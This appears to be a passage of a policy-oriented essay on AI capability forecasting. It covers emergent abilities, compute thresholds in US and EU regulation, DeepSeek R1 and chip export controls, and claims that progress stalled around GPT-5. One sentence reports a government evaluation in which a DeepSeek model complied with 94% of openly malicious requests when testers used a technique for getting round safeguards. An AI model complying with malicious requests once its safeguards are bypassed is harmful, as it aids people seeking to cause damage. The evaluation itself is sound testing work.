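Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for correct digits, the leap became a steady rise. When they still required a fully correct answer but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced a leap on purpose by counting an image classifier as successful only if it labelled several images correctly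 in a row.

Stanford HAI's public account of this finding, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), made a stronger claim than the paper. In it, Rylan Schaeffer said of human-level AI that "we should be able to see it coming". The paper says it should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

For many purposes, the strict score is what matters. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei made this argument about arithmetic, where only the right answer is useful. Similarly, a ten-step attack on a computer network might work only if every step does. If an AI agent improves from 80% to 95% on each step, its success rate on the whole attack rises more than fivefold. That is a real change for the defender, even if partial credit would have given earlier warning of it.

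Partial credit also helps a forecaster only if someone has chosen the right task and tested smaller models on it. Developers can predict *loss*, a model's average error in predicting the next token, quite accurately from the amount of training. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), on which Schaeffer also worked, acknowledges that predictions of particular abilities are much less reliable.

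Some leaps also remain when researchers use a gradual score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and tested them at many points during training. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The probability the models gave to the right answer followed the same pattern, so scoring each answer as right or wrong did not cause the leap.

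Chance can also affect whether progress looks sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random seed, which determines things such as a model's starting values. Even on a continuous score, the models fell into two groups, one much better than the other. A developer that trains one model of each size might therefore see a leap where many runs at each size would show a gradual rise in the share of models that succeed.

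Loss can fall smoothly even when particular skills improve suddenly. If a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, the average will still improve smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives this some support. It reports sharp gains in the probability of the correct token, and also that altering a few internal components of the model could produce an ability early. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that scoring rules explain some reported cases but not all, and that it is still unclear which leaps in behaviour reflect real changes inside a model.

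### Why lawmakers counted computing operations

In 2023 lawmakers needed to decide which models to regulate without waiting for anyone to test them. They chose *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For most language models it is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Since large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and most small firms.

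Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own.

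Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the classification, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold based on other criteria, such as benchmark results or number of users.

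Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. The EU's rule therefore covered the strongest models of 2023, while the American threshold was set for the next generation.

Compute is a reasonable guide to a model's general level of ability if developers use similar methods. More compute generally means lower loss, and Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size. But they held the data and design constant, and developers keep changing both. By early 2023, Meta's LLaMA-13B had beaten the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. Compute is also a poor guide to which specific abilities a model will have, as the dispute over emergence showed.

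### What weakened compute as a guide

*Efficiency gains* let developers build more capable models under a fixed compute threshold each year. In 2024, researchers including Epoch AI staff estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 could be matched three years later with about 4 × 10^23, far below the EU's threshold.

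Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, added another problem, because the thresholds do not count the compute a model uses to answer each question. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens before answering uses about 2 × 10^15 operations, which is negligible next to a training run. Writing ten times as many tokens may let the model solve a harder problem, but its training compute stays the same.

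OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI had found that it was cheaper to improve a smaller model with extra training in reasoning than to build a larger one. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, and Epoch expected later models to use more compute again. If the estimate is right, a regulator who judged the two models' capability by training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

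This is a smaller problem for a threshold that only selects models for closer examination. GPT-5 was probably well above 10^25, so the EU's rule would have selected both models. But as training compute rises, a fixed threshold selects too many models. Epoch counted more than 30 above 10^25 by mid-2025, including some that were no longer near the frontier. A regulator can raise the threshold, but a higher one is more likely to miss a small, efficient model with a dangerous ability.

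### What became of the thresholds

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its 10^26 and 10^23 reporting thresholds. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule but never completed it. The first public models that Epoch placed above 10^26 came out after the revocation, so the government could not see how well the higher threshold worked on released models. After Claude Mythos in 2026, federal policy moved towards triggers based on what a model can do.

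California kept the 10^26 figure in SB 53, a state law of September 2025 that uses it to define a frontier model and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of the law's stricter duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue threshold makes sense as a way to limit paperwork but less sense as a measure of danger, because it exempts small developers from those duties even if they train a very large model.

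The EU's 10^25 presumption still appears to be in force in late 2026. The duties for new models began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines count reasoning training and the production of synthetic training data towards the total, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions, so they close only part of the gap that o1 opened. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and can already designate a smaller model if it learns of a dangerous ability in time.

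## DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and what it was taken to show

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the American compute threshold, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, fell about 17% in a day. Some people concluded that the United States had lost its lead in AI, some that its limits on chip exports to China had failed, and some that nothing unexpected had happened. Most evaluations since then have put Chinese models several months behind American ones.

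### What DeepSeek released

R1 was built on V3, a general language model that DeepSeek released in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it is a *mixture of experts*, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many small networks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 scores of 88.5% on MMLU and 59.1% on GPQA, close to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations (six per active parameter per token), about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

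Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model. They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned without any human examples of reasoning. For each question in mathematics or programming, the model wrote 16 answers and a program marked them. The training method then compared each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

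advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so training works only if the base model already succeeds occasionally.

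R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of this training, each with 32 questions. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became longer as it started checking its own work. Those answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a further 800,000 training samples and a second phase of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 71.5% on GPQA's hardest questions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

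### Where the $5.6 million figure comes from

The $5.6 million often quoted as the cost of R1 is DeepSeek's figure for training V3. That training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which comes to $5.576 million. R1's extra training used 512 of these chips for about 278 hours, or roughly $285,000 at the same price.

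The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also omits salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion. At that average price, the 2,048 chips in V3's training cluster would cost about $41 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-series model. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for this stage are probably too few to include training that model.

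The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. It concludes that DeepSeek's result was consistent with the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its computing needs.

Comparisons of V3 with American models varied widely. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 11 times as many GPU-hours on better chips and performed no better. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which suggests that it cost closer to five or ten times as much as V3.

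Costs were already falling quickly. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell fourfold each year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models. A model like V3 should then cost an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier, or $3.8 million if Sonnet cost $30 million. Keeping the factor of two but replacing the fourfold rate with the eight-month halving time estimated by researchers including Epoch staff gives $5.3 million, and an older estimate of 1.68-fold a year gives $8.9 million. V3's cost of $5.6 million surprised many people, but it was not a jump because it falls within the range of these predictions.

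Amodei had reasons to play down a competitor, and his argument addresses R1's cost better than its training method. *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that he ignored R1-Zero, which the ARC Prize team considered significantly more important than R1. OpenAI had released o1 four months earlier without publishing its training method, but outsiders could now see that simple rewards for correct answers produced strong reasoning.

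### Four readings of the release

Some observers took R1 to show that the American lead in AI was gone. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek's model was roughly level with the best American ones. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". President Trump made the milder claim that it was a "wake-up call" for American industry. R1 did roughly match o1 on mathematics and programming tests, but o1 was already released, so the comparison did not show how R1 compared with models American companies still had in development.

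Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that export controls had failed, arguing that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. He also wanted to sell more chips in China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes the more modest claim that controls cannot completely prevent China from developing near-frontier models, and DeepSeek's V3 supports that claim.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, argued that the export controls had not yet had time to take full effect, and Amodei made a similar case. The United States had restricted sales of the H100 in 2022 but allowed the H800 until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought its training chips legally. The cluster that trained V3 was about 4% of DeepSeek's reported stock of chips, and Amodei thought the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that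 the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

*V3's cost was on trend.* This was Amodei's view, and it is compatible with either view of the controls.

Investors seem to have reasoned that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, because companies had always spent such savings on training better models. The cost figure that alarmed investors had already been public for a month. Nvidia's shares recovered, and in July 2025 the company became the first worth $4 trillion.

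Official statements conflicted on how DeepSeek had got its chips. Howard Lutnick told senators at his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary that DeepSeek had found ways around the export controls. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with them.

### What governments decided

Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks, as did several South Korean ministries and American states including Texas and New York. The orders named DeepSeek, so their link to its release is well documented. But officials were mainly concerned that the app sent users' data to China, which would have applied equally to a weaker model. The bans therefore depended on the app's popularity rather than on any of the four readings.

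The connection with chip policy is much less clear. The Biden administration had issued its last major chip rule a week before R1 came out. In late January, the leaders of the House committee on China cited DeepSeek when they asked for restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell there. The government imposed a licence requirement in April, but gave a different reason, and later reversed course twice:

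| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | The chips might go into a Chinese supercomputer |
| July–August 2025 | The government agrees to license H20 sales, then takes 15% of the revenue | Keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers | Strengthening American technology companies |
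| November 2026 | New limits on renting chips abroad and on sales to five countries | Stopping companies from evading existing controls |

R1 may have contributed to the April decision, but nobody has published evidence that it was decisive. R1 cannot explain why the same administration loosened the rules three months later. Huang's lobbying is a more likely influence on the H200 decision. The Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that he had spent months arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their competitors there. The Information article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

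Under the November 2026 rule, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licences for advanced chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. The day after the government issued the rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even licensed chips to China, but didn't explain why. Beijing had also been limiting purchases, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

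R1's clearest link to policy is in model testing. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI started with DeepSeek's.

### How far behind DeepSeek was

CAISI published its first results in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance, which contradicted DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had nonetheless risen nearly 1,000% since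 January.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method similar to the one behind Epoch's capabilities index, but on CAISI's scale each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

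To turn the gap into months, an analyst finds when the leading models reached the follower's level. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. If the frontier rises steadily,

lag in months = gap in points / points gained per month.

The leading American models had gained about 460 points in those eight months, or 58 a month. V4's statistical margin of 28 points is therefore worth only about half a month. The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. Some of CAISI's own results show why:

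| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% |

On familiar tests of science and mathematics, V4 matched an American model from two months earlier, but it was well behind on newer or private tests. The gap may have arisen because developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not. V4 may also have been weaker at long tasks.

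A sceptic could object that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, described the 2025 evaluation as a comparison with "adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. These are good reasons to check the political summary against the numbers. But CAISI chose its 2026 benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score. It also found V4 cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that did not suit its department. The finding of a lag does not depend on CAISI alone either:

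| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek V3 and American models | 7–10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

These estimates measure different things, since the best open-weight model is not necessarily Chinese or made by DeepSeek. They also all depend on how fast the leading models improve. If the length of cyber task that leading models can manage doubles every four months, a model four months behind can manage tasks half as long, and one seven months behind can manage tasks less than a third as long. If the leaders improved half as fast, the same gap in task length would equal a lag of twice as many months.

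In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and many people drew the same conclusions as they had from R1. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quotes analysts who thought K3 could reduce the gap between Chinese and American models to weeks. Moonshot said K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). It did rank third on one general index. But days later, K3 scored 32.2% in a joint cyber evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, in which top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). By September, K3 had fallen to ninth on the general index because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of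 AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Whether the chip controls worked

If the export controls were going to constrain DeepSeek later, its lag behind leading US models should have grown as frontier models came to need more chips. Amodei put the lag at 7–10 months, and 16 months later CAISI put it at eight. These estimates show no clear growth, though their methods differ too much to rule out a small change.

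Some restricted chips also got past the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to 1 million chips. Amodei argued in 2025 that a million chips would be hard to smuggle. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers trained them on banned chips. If these findings are right, the eight-month lag is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would do.

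The gap may have begun to widen late in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites estimates that put it at three to six months in September and up to nine months by late November. It also cites a report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of chips. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), a Chinese telecoms analyst expected the gap to last for some time.

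But at the same time, American companies were making it harder to train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called *distillation*. Guo and colleagues say that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not add these answers intentionally. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of deliberately extracting capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. Analysts cannot yet tell how much of any widening of the gap comes from the loss of chips and how much from the loss of American models' answers.

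Better estimates of the lag might not settle the policy argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that many Americans are "still living in the DeepSeek shock", although evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

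## Claims that progress had stalled, from late 2024 to GPT-5

In November 2024, journalists reported that larger training runs were producing smaller gains than developers had hoped for, and many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling. Many drew the same conclusion in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many of its users were disappointed. Both complaints had some basis, but the leading models kept improving throughout this period.

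### The reports of November 2024

The Information reported that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. According to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the company's next large model, code-named Orion, had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3 and was not consistently better at programming. A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

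Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of larger training runs, said that the gains from scaling up *pre-training* had plateaued. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled text. In the Reuters article that quoted him, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) also mentioned a shortage of new text, hardware failures and limited electricity.

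Developers were worried in 2024 because some models had improved less than planned. They had already accepted that each further gain would cost much more than the last. Dario Amodei expected the cost of training a leading model to rise from $100 million to $100 billion within years. If each tenfold increase in cost improves a model by the same amount, the first improvement costs an extra $900 million and the third costs an extra $90 billion.

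Later data suggest that the reports were right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its smaller successor, GPT-5, outperformed it. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year on its capabilities index (ECI) since September 2024. The frontier gained about 8 points a year before progress accelerated in April 2024. The comparison doesn't isolate pre-training, because developers were also moving effort and computing power to reasoning models, but it is consistent with pre-training still producing gains, though somewhat smaller ones.

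AI as a whole was not necessarily slowing down. The same Reuters article described another way to improve models, which was to give them more computation when they answer, as OpenAI had done with o1 two months earlier. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times as long. Poker is a narrow case, but it showed that the returns to one method are weak evidence about the returns to another.

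Some commentators still concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a Georgetown policy analysis, Sparks (2024) warned that explosive growth might be ending and that the industry had to innovate or face a "Third AI Winter", but did not mention o1. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit" and that models might need different training approaches. She was right about the training approaches, which developers were already adopting.

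### How much o3 showed

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for o3, o1's successor. The best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. Models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI also claimed that o3 scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, where most rival models scored around 2%.

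These scores were strong evidence against a general stall, but they did not reliably predict how the released product would perform. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave it 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against quoting that figure because the model tended to finish easier puzzles first. Epoch AI measured o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

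Several things had changed. The released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and it had less computation per question. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it makes the score harder to compare with GPT-4o's 5%. FrontierMath had also changed between the two tests. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of its questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Outsiders cannot tell from the total scores how much each of these affected the results.

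The new method also had diminishing returns. Using 172 times as much computation raised o3's ARC-AGI-1 score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. ARC Prize later estimated that the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. An official could reasonably have concluded that there was a new source of progress, but not that it would be cheap or would last.

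The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government (2025) published on 29 January, handled this well. It was finished before the o3 results, so its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the note says the early results indicate "significantly stronger performance than any previous model" on several of the hardest tests. In contrast, *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, reported a score of 75.7% for OpenAI's "latest models" and compared it with 64.2% for people. The o3 model that was later released scored below that human figure at both settings ARC Prize could score reliably. Its score of 53% was still ten times GPT-4o's, so the primer was right that models had improved a lot and only overstated how much of that improvement people could use.

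### Why GPT-5 looked small

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some of the disappointment was about the product. The *router*, which chose a model for each question, broke at launch, and users disliked the usage limits and the colder personality. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, then brought it back after protests. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

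The name raised expectations too. Evans (2025), in *17 August 2025*, called GPT-5 a continuation of two or three years of steady improvement, and attributed the backlash partly to the "5" and partly to OpenAI's talk of superintelligence. GPT-4 had come 34 months after GPT-3 and was far better, so people expected another leap of that kind. There had been one since GPT-4, but OpenAI had released most of it already under other names:

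| Compared with | Released | GPT-5's lead on the ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 24 | 10 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7 | 11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 3 | 10 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 2 | 13 |

The lead shrinks from 24 points to 2, while the pace of progress hardly changes. When capability rises at a steady rate, a model released sooner after the last one gains less. At 14 points a year, Epoch's estimate for the frontier since September 2024, a model released after a year gains 14 points and one released after seven weeks gains about 2. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the median stay at the top since then has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued when GPT-5 came out that frequent releases make each step smaller and progress feel slower.

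GPT-5 was three points better than o3, but the same step looks large on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon was 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of 77% in under four months. That implies a doubling time of about 137 days, close to the 131 days METR calculated from all its models since 2023.

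A gain of 2 points is also close to the limit of what the ECI can detect. Epoch's 90% interval for o3 is about 3 points wide. Assuming the scores of o3-pro and GPT-5 have independent errors of that size, a measured gain of 2 points is about three times as likely if progress was continuing at 14 points a year as if it had stopped. Someone who had thought these equally likely should then have put the chance that progress had stopped at about 25%, so GPT-5 was mild evidence against a plateau. It barely helped distinguish 14 points a year from 6, which would have been a serious slowdown, so analysts had to wait for more models to tell which was right. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in a table from Epoch AI, 4 points above GPT-5 after a little over three months, which is what 14 points a year predicts.

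Comparing GPT-5 directly with GPT-4 should have avoided the problem of small steps, but GPT-4 had left little room for improvement on some benchmarks. New Scientist wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* disputes this claim. On MMLU, GPT-3 had scored about 44% and GPT-4 about 86%, so GPT-5 could gain at most about 14 points, compared with GPT-4's 42. Epoch AI compared the two generations on benchmarks that were prominent in each one's own period and found dramatic gains in both. It calls this method naive, with reason, because benchmarks usually become prominent while models can still improve a lot on them.

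GPT-5 also did not test whether larger training runs still produced better models, so commentators were wrong to take it as proof that scaling had failed. OpenAI had chosen not to make it much bigger than its predecessors, and Epoch estimated that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What officials made of it

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he described "strong improvement" across the leading companies and said that the situation could change, although people often cite the post as a claim that AI had plateaued. He denied that there was a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves the others behind.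 His evidence was that the leading models scored about the same, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths.

That was good evidence against the idea that one company already had a runaway lead, but weak evidence about the speed of progress, because five companies that all improve very quickly will also stay close together. It also did not rule out a later take-off. Most forecasters who expected one thought it would begin after AI had taken over much of AI research, which had not happened by August 2025. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, saying that the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong", but one model on the existing trend could not prove that.

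AI companies had also changed how they talked about AGI. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build it, but by August he was saying that the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). An official who took cues from the industry would have heard less about AGI just as GPT-5 seemed to confirm that AGI was far away.

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would come to believe AI progress was slowing and feel less urgency about preparing for advanced AI. Decisions are hard to trace to that belief. The Trump administration had published its deregulatory AI Action Plan in July, before GPT-5 came out. The deal that gave the government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China emerged within days of the launch, but White House technology policy staff reportedly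 had not vetted it, so a technical judgement about GPT-5 probably didn't cause it. GPT-5 gave Sacks a new argument for a policy he already supported, and Fortune (2026) reported that he was still arguing against AI pessimism in January 2026.

Other public bodies moved the opposite way. California passed SB 53 in September. On 15 October the team behind the *International AI Safety Report* issued an extra update on capabilities and risks. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents it as support for informed policymaking. The team gave its reason in the title of a Transformer article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A model that disappointed chatbot users could still worry a security agency. The team noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would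 help someone make biological weapons.

### The sceptics' best evidence

The strongest argument for a plateau was that benchmark scores had risen much faster than the amount of work people could hand over to AI. In August 2025, METR published a study in which AI agents often wrote code that worked but could not be used as it was because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring might overstate how useful agents were. Its time horizon estimates also supported the argument. On the original tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about one and a half times as long as o3's, but its 80% horizon, which mattered more to people who needed dependable results, was only 25 minutes, compared with 20 for o3.

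Ordinary users also had little room to notice an improvement. If a model already answers 95 of someone's 100 everyday questions well, a perfect model would improve only five answers, while the person could notice a colder tone in all 100. In the launch review *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford called the model incremental on benchmarks and "meh" in experts' impressions, but disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations.

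Adoption was uneven. The Centre for Future Generations' primer cites a McKinsey survey in which 65% of respondents reported regularly using generative AI, nearly double the share ten months earlier. It also cites a Pew survey in which only about a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot. Sparks pointed to banks whose profit margins had not increased. These are good reasons to doubt forecasts of rapid economic change, but firms can be slow to use a technology that is improving quickly, as factory owners were with electricity.

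The complaint about reliability largely held up through 2026. Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in agents' reliability over two years of releases. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI, whose staff know the tools as well as anyone, still failed at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The complaint about benchmarks held up for work that a computer cannot check, such as designing a useful evaluation. METR found in late 2026 that models were still poor at this.

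Capability kept improving despite these problems, contrary to claims that it had stalled. Epoch's index rose at about 14 points a year into September 2026, and METR's 80% horizon reached an hour and a half by spring 2026. METR had changed its tasks since it measured GPT-5, but if the change raised GPT-5's 80% horizon in the same proportion as its 50% horizon, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes on the new tasks, and the horizon would still have more than doubled. The shortage of text and the cost of training were real obstacles, but developers got round them well enough to avoid an AI winter.

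### Preparing for uneven progress

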